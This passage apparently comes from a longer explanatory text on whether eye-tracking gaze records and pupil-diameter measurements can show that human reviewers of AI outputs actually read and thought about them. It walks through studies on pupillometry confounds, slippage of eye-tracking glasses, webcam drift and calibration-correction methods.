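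According to n-tv, testers found the beeping warnings annoying, and drivers can switch them off until they next start the car.

de Winter and other researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied a different use of the same cameras. They argue that people are probably not suited to supervising driving automation, so the person should drive and the computer should take over only when the driver's eyes leave the road. A comparable arrangement for office work would have the person write the report and the AI check it.

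The EU rules also forbid the system to identify the driver and let it keep only the data it needs to operate, whereas an employer's record of a review would be of little use without the reviewer's name. The basic approval test is less demanding than workplace use would be, because it allows a test driver with no glasses, hat or beard.

### When gaze never reaches the evidence

The EU system uses gaze only to detect and warn people who look away. It does not certify that everyone else is paying attention. This is sensible, because a person can hardly read a detailed document without looking at it, but can look at it without taking it in.

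A numerical example shows how different the two kinds of evidence are. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 70% chance that a reviewer read a key paragraph. The tracker registers gaze on the paragraph 98% of the time when a reviewer has read it, and 60% of the time when the reviewer has not. (The second figure is a guess, but it matches the share of radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla among those who missed it.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that the reviewer read the paragraph, given recorded gaze on it, is

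(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 79%

If the tracker registers no gaze on the paragraph, the auditor's estimate of the chance falls by 60 percentage points, to 10%. A registered gaze raises the estimate by nine points.

The second result depends heavily on the tracker working. Suppose the tracker loses the relevant data one time in five and the analyst counts lost data as not looking. If the analyst then accused a reviewer with no recorded gaze of skipping the paragraph, the accusation would be wrong 49% of the time.

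The auditor also has to know that the reviewer had no other way of getting the information, such as reading the document the day before, printing it, or asking a colleague what it said. For a large warning light or a coloured status bar, not looking is much weaker evidence. The inference works best for small print that the reviewer had not seen before and that appeared in only one place.

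## Pupil diameter as a measure of mental effort

A gaze record can show that a reviewer looked at a paragraph, but not that they thought about it. Pupils widen slightly when people think hard, so pupil diameter might provide some evidence of that thought.

### Remembering strings of digits

In a 1966 experiment, Kahneman and Beatty had students listen to up to seven digits, wait two seconds and repeat them at one digit per second. Beatty (1980), in *A Pupillometric Index of Operator Workload*, describes how the students' pupils widened with each digit they heard and narrowed again with each digit they said. The more digits they had heard, the wider their pupils were during the pause.

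Pupil size also depended on the task. The students' pupils widened much more when they had to add 1 to each of four digits, turning 4-8-2-5 into 5-9-3-6, than when they repeated the digits. In a 1967 follow-up with Pollack, people did the adding task while also trying to detect a visual signal. They were worst at detecting it when their pupils were widest in the adding task, which supports the idea that pupil size follows the load on a limited mental capacity.

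Researchers call this small dilation the task-evoked pupil response. It occurs whether people hear the material or see it on a screen. Klingner, Tversky and Hanrahan, in *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*, found similar patterns of dilation in both cases after controlling for visual influences on the pupil.

The pupil can even dilate when a person notices something. Beatty cites an experiment by Hakerem and Sutton in which people watched for very faint flashes. Their pupils dilated when they detected a flash but not when they missed one. In principle, pupil measurements might help distinguish a radiologist who saw the gorilla from one who looked straight at it and missed it. But Hakerem and Sutton knew when each flash appeared. A reader fixates on a new spot several times a second, faster than the pupil responds, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap.

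Mathôt (2018) explains in *Pupillometry* how alertness widens the pupil. A ring of muscle around the pupil narrows it, and muscle fibres arranged like spokes widen it. The locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that is most active when a person is alert, excites the nerves that widen the pupil and inhibits those that narrow it. Pupil size therefore reflects general alertness, regardless of what the person is alert to.

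Other triggers act on the same muscles at different speeds:

| Trigger | Effect on the pupil | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Small dilation | Usually peaks after 1–2 s and can last as long as the effort |
| Sudden sound or other surprise | Small dilation | Peaks after 0.5–1 s |
| Brighter view | Large constriction | Starts after 0.2 s, complete by about 1.5 s |
| Darker view | Large dilation | Can take 10–30 s |
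| Looking from a far object to a near one | Constriction | Complete about 2 s after the cue to look |

The timing for mental effort comes from *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants*. Mathôt illustrates most of the other timings with recordings of his own eyes, so the exact times will vary from person to person.

### Measuring change from a baseline

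Because people's pupils differ in size, researchers usually measure the change from a baseline:

response at time t = pupil size at time t − mean pupil size just before the item

*PupEyes*, a software library for eye-movement data, subtracts the baseline pupil diameter from later measurements by default. If a reviewer's pupils average 4.00 mm just before a claim appears and measure 4.18 mm 1.5 seconds later, the response is 0.18 mm.

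A blink can distort this calculation. Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018), in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data*, warn that blinks and data loss can make the pupil seem unrealistically small during the baseline. If a closing eyelid reduces one of 20 baseline samples from 4.00 to 1.50 mm, the mean falls to 3.875 mm. The response then appears to be 0.305 mm, about 70% too large.

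Continuous work can also raise the baseline. A reviewer who is still thinking about the previous item might start the next one with pupils of 4.15 mm. A peak of 4.18 mm would then count as a response of only 0.03 mm. A short pause between items, with a blank screen of the same brightness, would give a better baseline but slow the work down.

### Bright pages and dark screens

Pupil diameter ranges from about 2 to 8 mm, mainly because of light, and thought has a far smaller effect. *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants* reports that demanding tasks can widen the pupil by as much as 20%, which would be 0.8 mm for a 4 mm pupil.

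A programmer reviewing AI-written code in a dark editor might have pupils of 5.5 mm. If they open a specification on a white page, the brighter light could shrink their pupils to 3.5 mm. Even if the effort of understanding the specification adds 0.2 mm, the measured diameter still falls by 1.8 mm. When they return to the editor, their pupils widen by about 2 mm over the next 10 to 30 seconds, which an auditor could mistake for enormous effort. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the light changed after the baseline was measured.

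Turning towards a window causes the same problem. The pupils can constrict within a second and take many more to recover, so a brief look outside can distort the measurement of the next item. According to *Working memory load predicts visual search efficiency* (Attar, Schneps and Pomplun, 2016), the pupil responds to the brightness of the spot a person looks at as well as to that of the surroundings. Looking from a dark photograph to the white margin beside it could therefore affect the measurement too.

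Bright light also makes the effect of effort on the pupil harder to detect. Pan, Klímová and colleagues (2022), in *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance*, had people judge spoken sums while looking at a blank screen in a dark room. Some sums were easy ("81 plus 1 equals 83") and others were hard ("42 minus 18 equals 24"). The screen showed ten brightness levels, from 0.92 to 233 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), for a minute each. The researchers analysed data from 19 people.

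The curves fitted to pupil size across the ten levels of screen brightness had a maximum, for a dark screen, of 7.35 mm during hard sums and 7.14 mm during easy ones. Their minimums, for a bright screen, did not differ significantly. In the middle of the brightness range, the curves suggest that making the screen about 50% brighter would cancel the effect of the harder sums on pupil size.

Pan and colleagues recommend a brightness of about 5 to 37 cd/m² for experiments that use pupil diameter to measure mental effort. Office monitors commonly show a white page at 100 to 300 cd/m², so an ordinary document is close to the worst background for measuring a reviewer's effort.

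Beatty hoped researchers could compare pupil responses across quite different tasks and laboratories, because earlier work suggested the response did not depend on the pupil's starting size. Pan and colleagues' results make that doubtful, at least for effort lasting minutes.

### Separating effort from light

Keeping the light constant is the most dependable solution. Pan and colleagues played the sums through headphones so that the screen did not change. A review tool could show every output and source on the same grey background, but it could not control the light from a paper chart or a window. Sun and colleagues may not have kept the light constant when they compared fact-checkers with and without an AI advice panel.

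Alternatively, software could predict the pupil size that light alone would produce and subtract it from the measured size. Pfleging and colleagues built a model that relates pupil diameter to both workload and lighting, and the scene camera on eye-tracking glasses could roughly measure brightness. But the prediction would have to be accurate to perhaps 0.1 mm to reveal an effect of 0.2 mm.

The effects of mental effort and screen brightness on pupil size are difficult to separate because they combine differently in different people. In the best-fitting models for eight of Pan and colleagues' 19 participants, effort widened the pupils mainly on dark and moderately bright screens. For two others, it widened them by about the same amount at every brightness. Five other patterns best fitted the remaining nine.

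The pupil's light response also depends on how people interpret what they see. Mathôt describes experiments in which pupils constricted more for pictures that contained a sun, even though these were no brighter than the other pictures. Pupils were also smaller when people read words such as "sun" than when they read words such as "night". These effects are generally small, from less than 1% to about 5% of pupil size, but 5% of a 4 mm pupil is 0.2 mm, which is about the difference in diameter that Pan and colleagues found between hard and easy sums.

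Another approach is to measure the pupil's brief responses to individual events. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that brightness did not change the effect of mental load on these responses, though it did change the effect on sustained pupil size. But they compared only two screens, of about 11 and 28 cd/m², and acknowledged that this choice might explain the result. A white page can be several times brighter than either screen.

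The light response can itself reveal covert attention, which eye trackers can rarely detect. When people keep their eyes on the centre of a display that is bright on one side and dark on the other, their pupils are smaller if they are attending to the bright side. Mathôt reports that this can reveal which side a person is attending to on a single trial with about 90% accuracy. However, the method needs a display with a bright side and a dark side, which a page of text does not have.

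### Other reasons for wide and narrow pupils

If a reviewer's pupils widen by 0.2 mm at a particular paragraph under constant light, the reviewer may be thinking hard about the text, but may also be surprised by what it says, worried about a deadline or startled by a door. Mathôt considers attempts to link dilation to one specific mental process "doomed to fail", because anything that activates the mind can widen the pupil.

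*Cortical modulation of pupillary function*, a 2019 systematic review, found 242 papers on pupil size during thought or emotion. Researchers used the pupil as an index of mental effort in 181 of them, and the other 61 concerned emotional arousal. Effort is a reasonable explanation for wider pupils in an experiment that changes only the difficulty of a sum, but an employer who records ordinary work cannot control for other causes, such as emotional arousal, in the same way.

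Pupils also widen at both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, according to *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal*. A person who checks an AI's decisions about violent images could therefore have wide pupils without examining those decisions. Being monitored could also widen the pupils of anyone it makes anxious.

Narrow pupils also have several possible causes. The item may be easy, or the reviewer may be expert enough to judge it with little effort, tired, or no longer trying. Most of Pan and colleagues' participants had smaller pupils later in the session, at the same level of difficulty, perhaps because they had got used to the task. An employer who compared a reviewer's pupil size in the first and second hours could therefore mistake the effect of practice for a loss of interest.

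The pupil can also stop widening when a task demands too much. Beatty reports that the response grew until people had to remember about seven digits, roughly the most they could recall without errors. Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) went beyond that limit by giving 22 students strings of 5, 9 and 13 digits. The students' pupils widened as the load grew, stopped widening near the limit of the students' memory, and narrowed once the load exceeded it.

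The same pupil size can therefore occur under a moderate load or an excessive one. A reviewer overwhelmed by a long, confusing output might have the same pupil size as a colleague working comfortably on a short one. An alarm that sounds only when pupils are wide could miss the overwhelmed reviewer, who needs help most.

### Predicting workload from pupils

Despite these problems, studies that use several eye measures often find pupil diameter a more consistent marker of effort than the others, according to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* (2024). Researchers have therefore tried to build software that estimates workload from pupil diameter.

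In *One size does not fit all*, Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025) recorded three people for about 7 to 11 hours each. The participants, who included members of the research team, handled four tasks at once in a simple flight simulator. They wore a Pupil Core headset, the model used in the intensive-care study, and chest electrodes that recorded their heartbeat. After each five-minute run, they rated their workload from 1 to 7.

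A machine-learning model used about 12 seconds of data at a time. It distinguished easy from hard runs with 70.5% accuracy, and low from high ratings with 80.4%. Always predicting "low" would have achieved 71% accuracy on the ratings. The published results also imply that the model identified only 44% of the high-workload data.

Even these results may be too favourable. A five-minute run yields about 24 stretches of 12 seconds, all with the same difficulty and rating. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing but do not say whether they kept all the stretches from a run together. If they didn't, the model could have identified a run by, say, the participant's heart rate that day and repeated the rating it had learned for that run. They also did not test the model on a fourth person.

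Models trained on one person did better than a model trained on all three people. The personal models predicted the exact rating correctly 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the shared model. An employer using personal models would have to collect hours of rated work from every reviewer before the check could start. Pupil diameter and average heart rate were among the most useful measurements, but the researchers did not report how well pupil data worked alone.

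*An experiment to explore the sensitivity of measuring mental effort* tested 48 people, mostly university students, on a version of Tetris that ranged from very easy to extremely hard. Average pupil diameter rose with difficulty clearly enough to distinguish the levels. Predicting effort from new data was harder, and the paper calls the accuracy of its two neural networks "limited but promising".

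Some of the difference between levels could have come from where players looked. The tracker was a Tobii T120, and Hooge and colleagues cite a test showing that this model undercorrects for foreshortening error, an apparent change in pupil size when the eye turns relative to the camera. If the blocks pile up faster on harder levels, players will look at a different part of the screen, and the screen's overall brightness may change too.

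### Readers of AI-assisted news

Reading news is closer to reviewing AI outputs than playing Tetris is, and a study of news reading found almost no effect on pupil diameter. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, had people read short articles that an AI had edited or partly written. Everyone first read articles without a label about the AI's role. Then one group read articles with a one-line label, and the other read articles with a detailed one. The table gives the averages. The eye measurements come from 30 people.

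| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated load (out of 30) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Pupil diameter | 2.469 mm | 2.477 mm | 2.468 mm |
| Total fixation time | 53.5 s | 58.7 s | 49.5 s |
| Saccades | 208 | 222 | 187 |

People looked for significantly longer and made significantly more saccades with the one-line label than with the detailed one. Average pupil diameter differed by less than 0.01 mm, so the researchers did not test the difference statistically. They conclude that the labels changed how people distributed their attention without adding to their cognitive load.

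The self-ratings support that conclusion better than the pupil measurements do. Readers of unlabelled articles rated their load at an average of 10.4 for political articles and 8.0 for lifestyle ones, yet their pupils were no wider for the political articles (2.465 mm, against 2.473 mm for lifestyle). If the pupil measurements missed this difference, they could also have missed an effect of the labels.

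Prajod and colleagues suggest that curiosity about unfamiliar lifestyle topics widened readers' pupils and hid the extra effort of reading about politics. Bright light may be a simpler explanation. The readers' pupils were about 2.5 mm wide, near the bottom of the range, which suggests that the page was bright, and Pan and colleagues found that effort had almost no effect on pupil size when screens were bright. Averaging over nearly a minute of reading would also mask brief responses to difficult sentences.

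### Averages and single reviews

Pupil data can still answer some useful questions about review work, such as which of two review screens demands more effort. An organisation could give both screens the same brightness and layout, have the same people use them in random order, and compare the average pupil responses to similar items. Surprise, worry and stray thoughts would affect individual measurements, but these effects would tend to cancel out over many items.

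Suppose one screen adds 0.1 mm to the average response, and a reviewer's responses vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. With n items on each screen, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is

standard error = 0.2 × √(2/n)

With 50 items on each screen, the standard error is 0.04 mm. The 0.1 mm difference is 2.5 times that, so it would probably be detectable even with one reviewer.

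Suppose the organisation has the response to only one item and wants to know whether that item was one of the more demanding ones. If the responses are normally distributed, its best method is to set a threshold halfway between the two averages, which would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Comparing different people is no easier. The spread in Pan and colleagues' results implies that maximum pupil size had a standard deviation of about 0.5 mm across participants, while hard sums added only 0.21 mm. An auditor who knew one person's pupil size on a dark screen, but not their usual size, could tell hard sums from easy ones only about 58% of the time. The 58% figure is for measurements averaged over minutes of steady work in a dark room, with each person's head on a chin rest.

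## Tests of eye-tracking glasses that slip on the head

People who wear eye-tracking glasses at work talk, frown, rub their eyes and push the glasses back up their noses. Any of these can move the frame relative to the eyes. The calibration then no longer fits, and the gaze data become less accurate. Researchers call the growth of gaze error after calibration "calibration drift". Slippage is one cause. Changes in pupil size are another, and they shifted the recorded gaze in all the head-worn trackers tested in *The effect of pupil size on data quality in head-mounted eye trackers*.

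### How a slip of one millimetre becomes an error of six degrees

Turning the head does not in itself spoil the data, because the eye cameras and the scene camera turn with it. If a reviewer keeps looking at a paragraph while turning her head 20 degrees to the right, her eyes rotate 20 degrees to the left in their sockets, and the paragraph moves the same amount to the left in the scene video. The tracker records both changes, so the calculated gaze point stays on the paragraph.

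If the glasses slip on the head, the pupil moves across the eye camera's image although the eye has not turned, and the scene video hardly changes. A tracker that relies only on the centre of the pupil will record this as an eye movement.

Simple geometry gives the size of the error. Assume that the pupil lies r = 10 mm in front of the point around which the eye rotates. When the eye turns by an angle θ, the pupil moves sideways by r × sin θ. A slip of s millimetres moves the pupil by the same s in the camera's view, so the software calculates a false turn of

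θ = arcsin(s / r)

A slip of 1 mm gives an angular error of arcsin(0.1), or 5.7 degrees. On a screen 65 cm away, the error is about 65 times the slip, because 65 cm is 65 times 10 mm. If the glasses slide 1 mm down the nose, the recorded gaze moves about 6.5 cm up the screen. A slip of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to move it to the next line of text.

Trackers that also use the corneal reflection are less sensitive to slips, because a slip shifts the pupil and the reflection by nearly the same amount. The two shifts would match more closely if the lamps were far away, but in glasses the lamps sit only a few centimetres from the eye.

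This protection also makes gaze estimates more sensitive to mistakes in locating the pupil. If the reflection behaves like a point 5 mm in front of the eye's centre of rotation, a turn of 1 degree moves the pupil by 0.17 mm and the reflection by 0.09 mm in the same direction, so the line between them changes by only about 0.09 mm. A small mistake in locating the pupil then causes about twice the gaze error it would in a tracker that used the pupil alone. *Eye tracker calibration* quotes an older estimate by Crane and Steele that the accuracy of this method cannot be better than half a degree, because the pupil is not a stable reference.

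Other software builds a three-dimensional model of the eye and works out where the eyeball is relative to the camera. If the frame slips, the software can find the eyeball's new position and allow for it. According to the survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), some methods calculate the centre of the cornea from reflections, and others use only the shapes of features such as the pupil. A round pupil looks like an ellipse when the eye turns away from the camera, and the ratio of its short axis to its long axis is

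short axis / long axis = cos θ

The software can estimate the sphere on which the pupil moves from many such ellipses. This works worst when the eye points almost straight at the camera. At 5 degrees, one more degree of turn changes the ratio by only 0.002, compared with 0.011 at 40 degrees.

*Slippage-robust Gaze Tracking for Near-eye Display* (2022) presents a method of this kind but acknowledges that methods designed to resist slippage are less accurate overall than most of the best alternatives. The choice therefore depends on how much the wearer will move.

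### Talking, raising the eyebrows and moving the glasses

Niehorster, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of slippage on the data quality of head-worn eye trackers*, measured the effect of slips on four combinations of glasses and software:

- the Tobii Pro Glasses 2
- the SMI Eye Tracking Glasses 2.0, which are no longer on sale
- a Pupil Labs headset with the company's own software in its 3D mode
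- the same Pupil Labs headset with open-source software and a gaze method called Grip, which three of the researchers had developed

Nine people wore each combination twice while standing 1.5 m from a printed grid. After calibration, they looked at a target in the centre while they kept still for 10 seconds, repeated Swedish vowels, and raised their eyebrows about once a second. They then held the frame and moved it 1 to 2 cm from side to side, up and down, and towards and away from the face. They were supposed to keep looking at the target throughout, so any extra movement of the recorded gaze was probably error.

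| Setup | Still | Speaking | Raising eyebrows | Moving the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobii | 0.8° | 1.0° | 1.1° | 1.4–1.5° |
| Grip | 1.1° | 1.2° | 1.5° | 1.6–2.0° |
| SMI | 1.0° | 2.0° | 2.6° | 15–26° |
| Pupil Labs | 1.8° | 2.6° | 4.8° | 7.6–9.2° |

The figures are averages of each person's median error, so each person's error was larger than their median about half the time. At 65 cm, raising the eyebrows would increase the Pupil Labs error from 2.0 cm to 5.5 cm. A tracker that used only the pupil centre would show the same 3.5 cm of extra error after slipping about half a millimetre.

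Tobii and Pupil Labs had both advertised their systems as robust to slippage, but the test supported only Tobii's claim. Grip did much better than Pupil Labs' own software with the same headset, so most of the difference probably came from the software, although the two programs also ran the eye camera at different resolutions and speeds. Neither program used corneal reflections. An employer therefore can't tell from the hardware alone how well glasses handle slippage, which a software update could change.

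The Pupil Labs setup also lost 3% of samples when people kept still, 9% when they spoke, 30% when they raised their eyebrows and 25% to 47% when they moved the glasses. Lost samples do not count towards the average error, and Niehorster and colleagues think this may be why the setup's error was smaller than SMI's during the large movements.

The two setups that resisted slippage were less precise than the others at the start of the recordings, as expected from the geometry.

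At the end, participants carefully put the glasses back where they had been and looked at nine targets. The Tobii and Grip setups were about as accurate as at the start. The SMI and Pupil Labs setups were less accurate, especially SMI, and Pupil Labs lost 24% of its samples, up from less than 2% at the start. With a tracker that is sensitive to slippage, taking the glasses off to rub one's eyes could therefore spoil the rest of the recording, even if the wearer tries to put them back in exactly the same place.

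Validating before and after the session would reveal a lasting shift like this, but it can miss temporary ones. People usually keep quiet and still while they look at validation targets, so a reviewer could pass both validations even if her recorded gaze was several degrees off whenever she spoke. The intensive-care doctors wore a Pupil Labs headset and talked in front of the AI screen, so it also helped that the screen was large enough to tolerate some gaze error.

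Slippage can also make people seem to behave differently when they do not. Niehorster and colleagues cite a study in which Freeth and Bugembe used SMI glasses to compare how autistic and non-autistic people looked at parts of a face. The two groups may differ in how much they talk and move their own faces, so the glasses may have slipped more in one group. Software can also mistake a jolt of the frame for a saccade. A talkative reviewer could therefore appear to look around the screen more than a quiet colleague who read it the same way.

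### Walking and jumping with a strap

Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *How robust are wearable eye trackers*, tested six trackers during larger body movements. Four men, three of whom co-wrote the paper, kept their eyes on a green disc 1.65 m away. Over about two and a half minutes, they stood still, walked and skipped around it, jumped on the spot and stood still again. The researchers strapped every tracker tightly to the wearer's head.

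| Activity | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still at the start | 0.15° | 1.44° |
| Skipping | 0.62° | 4.8° |
| Jumping | 0.72° | 5.8° |
| Standing still at the end | 0.28° | 2.8° |

All six trackers were slightly less accurate at the end than at the start, including those that compensate for slippage. Hooge and colleagues suggest that the glasses had moved a little despite the straps.

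The researchers calculated these figures after subtracting each person's initial offset, the error already present when the test began. That offset may be the larger part of the total error. It reached 9.8 degrees vertically with the SMI glasses and 6.4 degrees horizontally with the Pupil Invisible, which needs no calibration, but stayed below 0.7 degrees with the Tobii Pro Glasses 3. Subtracting the offset makes sense in a study of movement, but a workplace recording would include it unless someone measured and removed it.

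Hooge and colleagues do not fully understand what caused the offsets. The glasses may have shifted between calibration and the first measurement. Another possible cause is that the Tobii glasses require calibration at about 1 m, but the target was almost twice as far from the eyes.

Apart from their offsets, the SMI glasses did about as well as the others. In the earlier study, their error had reached at least 15 degrees when people moved them by hand. Hooge and colleagues conclude that the straps prevented most of the slippage. This is plausible, but nobody moved the glasses by hand this time, and neither study compared the same movements with and without a strap.

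The earlier study also suggests that straps have limits. Its participants tightened the SMI's own headband and loosened it only to move the glasses by hand, but speaking still doubled the error from 1.0 to 2.0 degrees. A strap may hold glasses in place during a jump but do less to stop the face from moving underneath them.

Hooge and colleagues suggest that a tracker is accurate enough if its error is no more than half the smallest distance between the things the wearer might look at. With an error of 2.8 degrees on a screen 65 cm away, those things should be at least 6.4 cm apart.

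*The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by some of the same researchers that measured eye contact between people about 1.5 m apart. The glasses had offsets of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees, and the eyes and mouth were less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers counted any look at the face as eye contact. An employer could similarly ask whether a reviewer looked at a document at all, instead of which sentence they looked at.

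### Sessions of an hour or more

Both studies lasted minutes and used mostly older devices, and neither included the newer Neon. They show that glasses slip and that some trackers work much better than others when this happens, but they don't show how large the error would be after an hour of work.

Niehorster and colleagues cite a study by Santini and colleagues in which accuracy fell markedly during a long recording of people who moved freely, mainly because of slippage, but they do not say how far it fell. Even large collections of everyday recordings tend to have short sessions. *The visual experience dataset* contains 244 hours from 717 sessions, averaging about 20 minutes each, and its researchers could calibrate the gaze data in only 76% of the sessions.

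Extending the results of a short test to a whole session requires a guess about how glasses slip. Suppose the error grows by 0.5 degrees in two and a half minutes. If the frame slides steadily in one direction, the error will reach 12 degrees after an hour. If the frame makes many small slips in random directions, the typical error grows with the square root of time:

0.5 × √(60 / 2.5) = 2.4 degrees

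If the wearer keeps pushing the glasses back to the same place, the error may not build up. An employer who wants to use glasses for long sessions should therefore measure the drift by repeating the validation at intervals with its own reviewers and tasks.

### Drift in webcam trackers

Unlike glasses, a webcam stays in place while the head moves, which changes the size, angle and lighting of the eyes in the image. Webcams also have no infrared lamps, so software cannot use the corneal reflections that most laboratory trackers depend on.

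Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested Chiasm, a webcam eye tracker made by a company they co-founded, with 505 people on their own computers. Participants looked at 13 targets, played a three-minute shooting game that encouraged head movement, and looked at the targets again. The average error rose from 3.18 to 3.77 cm. In a separate group of 101 people who used the open-source tracker WebGazer, it rose from 5.62 to 6.18 cm, so both trackers lost about 0.6 cm of accuracy.

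Chiasm's headline error of 2.39 cm comes from an earlier check, immediately after calibration. The error was 0.79 cm larger at the next measurement, before anyone had played the game. Belopolsky and Perdreau think people looked less steadily at the later targets because these did not pulsate. Participants who failed the first check could repeat the setup up to twice, so part of the increase may come from people who passed partly by luck and did worse when measured again. Employers who let reviewers recalibrate until they pass should expect the same effect and report the error from a separate validation.

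The researchers also report that gaze shifted by an average of 0.37 cm during the game. This is the shift in the typical gaze position of the whole group, so one person's drift to the left can cancel another's drift to the right. The drift in an individual recording could be much larger.

### Correcting gaze with known targets

If the frame has slipped and then stayed in its new position, the error may be nearly the same everywhere the wearer looks. The simplest remedy is an offset correction, like the one that Pupil Labs applied to the Neon:

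offset = median of (true direction − recorded direction)

corrected direction = recorded direction + offset

The operator does this separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. Engel and Flohr (*From Laboratory to Road*, 2026) tested how well it works in a moving car. A driver wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at the licence plate of another vehicle and said aloud which vehicle it was. They then located the plate in the scene video and measured the angle between its centre and the recorded gaze. The average error across 41 scenes was 4.58 degrees. At a distance of 20 m, an error of that size would place the recorded gaze 1.6 m from the plate, perhaps on a different car.

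The same driver had also looked at targets indoors wearing the same glasses. Engel and Flohr took the median offset from six indoor recordings and added it to the gaze data from the road. The average error fell to 1.10 degrees, and accuracy improved in all 41 scenes.

The average error was already 4.08 degrees indoors, with stationary targets 2 m away, so the car was not the main problem. The gaze points for each target had a typical spread of only 0.31 degrees, which means the glasses were precise but consistently inaccurate.

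Engel and Flohr tested only one driver. They found that the offset varied from session to session, so they suggest updating the correction during use. An offset measured one day may be wrong the next, after the reviewer has put the glasses on again.

The error often varies across the screen as well, so a constant correction removes only part of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Calibration in Geometric Eye Tracking Systems*, compared several more flexible corrections. Twelve people wore a Pupil Labs Core headset 70 cm from a monitor and completed 163 trials. In each trial, the researchers used 18 known targets to fit the corrections and 32 others to test them.

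One of the simpler corrections can shift, rotate and enlarge or shrink the whole pattern of gaze points:

corrected position = s × R × p + t

Here p is the recorded position, s is the change of scale, R is a rotation and t is the shift. The correction has only four adjustable numbers, and it reduced the average error from 1.53 to 1.15 degrees. Adding a smooth map of the remaining errors reduced it to 1.03 degrees. A small neural network that combined seven corrections achieved 0.96 degrees, but the researchers had trained it on other trials by the same people, so it might do worse with somebody new. The four-number correction provided two-thirds of the total improvement.

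Although the paper's title mentions "drift", participants did not touch the headset after calibration, and the corrections mainly removed error left by the original calibration. They should also work after a slip, but only until the frame moves again. Each target stayed on the screen for six seconds, so a correction with 18 targets took 108 seconds. With six targets, which would take 36 seconds, the neural network still reduced the average error to about 1.06 degrees.

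A correction can also make a person's data worse. *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (2026) applied a linear correction to three virtual-reality headsets. With the HTC Vive Focus Vision, the median error fell from 2.41 to 1.48 degrees and nobody's accuracy got worse. The average error also fell with the other two headsets, but accuracy got worse for five people using one and eight using the other. It is therefore safest to test each person's correction on targets that were not used to fit it.

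### Finding targets in the wearer's own work

Stopping work every few minutes to look at dots would annoy most reviewers. In implicit recalibration, software instead finds moments when the wearer was probably looking at a known place and uses that place as a target. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *GazeAgent* with people working with their hands.

Their software first looks for moments when the wearer's head and gaze are steady and a hand is in view. An AI model that processes video and text then judges whether the task required the wearer to look at a precise spot. Putting a key into a lock qualifies, but reaching for a pillow does not. If the moment qualifies, the model marks the spot, such as the keyhole. The model does not receive the recorded gaze position, which could influence where it places the mark.

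After every four accepted moments, the software updates a correction of the form

horizontal correction = A × x + B × y + C

where x and y are the recorded gaze position. The vertical correction has three numbers of its own. A further correction for uneven errors across the view stays fixed.

Ten people wore Meta's Project Aria research glasses while they plugged in cables, filled in forms and did other precise tasks. Each recording took 20 to 30 minutes, including setup. In half the recordings, participants also adjusted the frame, jumped and jogged, and took the glasses off and put them back on.

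| Method | Median error without disturbances | Median error with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no personal calibration | 4.96° | 5.23° |
| Calibration at the start | 3.51° | 5.08° |
| Implicit recalibration | 2.61° | 2.84° |

The disturbances removed almost all the benefit of the initial calibration, leaving its error only 0.15 degrees below the general model's. Implicit recalibration kept most of its advantage and had a smaller error than the initial calibration for nine of the ten participants.

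But the researchers did not know exactly where participants were looking. They measured the error against the same kind of target that the software had used to correct the gaze data. If people tend to look slightly to the left of a keyhole, the software will learn to shift their recorded gaze to the right, and the measured error will fall even though the data have become less accurate. In a separate set of everyday recordings, pairs of human judges typically placed the same target 2.4 degrees apart. That is nearly as large as the remaining error in the table, so some of that error may come from the targets rather than the glasses.

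Of the 852 moments the software accepted, 66 (about 8%) also turned out not to qualify. If these were spread at random, about 27% of the groups of four would contain at least one. The method gives less weight to targets that disagree strongly with the others, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested how many false targets it can tolerate.

They also chose tasks that provided about 20 suitable moments per recording. A reviewer who mostly reads would provide fewer. The AI model needs about 24 GB of memory, too much for the glasses, so the researchers processed the recordings afterwards.

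### When the assumed target is wrong

Mouse clicks are a more obvious source of targets for office work, because people usually look at a button when they click it and the computer knows where the button is. Zhang and colleagues describe a virtual reality system by Hou and colleagues that uses the buttons people select by touch or with a controller as targets. Liu and colleagues list its error as 1.94 degrees with implicit calibration and 1.19 degrees with deliberate calibration.

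In a review tool, however, the most common click may be on "approve", and a reviewer who approves everything can learn to click it without looking. Suppose her eyes are on a spot 8 cm above the button when she clicks. The software uses the button's position as her true gaze point, so it calculates that her gaze data are 8 cm too high. If it averages this click with three accurate ones, it will move all her later gaze points 2 cm down the screen, or about four lines of text. The correction would be least reliable for the people an auditor most wants to identify, those who approve outputs out of habit.

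Corrections can go wrong in a similar way with text, because researchers often move stray fixations to the lines where they seem to belong, as in the study of chatbot answers. Al Madi (2025), in *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction*, tested this with artificial reading records in which the correct line of every fixation was known. He distorted the records and had 14 students and nine computer programs correct them. The four students he classed as experts did better than any program, while the other ten did about as well as the best programs. But he chose the experts partly by how accurately they had corrected the records, so some of the gap was inevitable.

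More importantly for an audit, all the artificial records imitated somebody reading the text, so the people and programs had to work out which line the reader was on, not whether anyone was reading. If a reviewer stared at the margin beside a document while thinking about something else, a method that moves each fixation to the nearest plausible line could make it look as if the reviewer had read the document.

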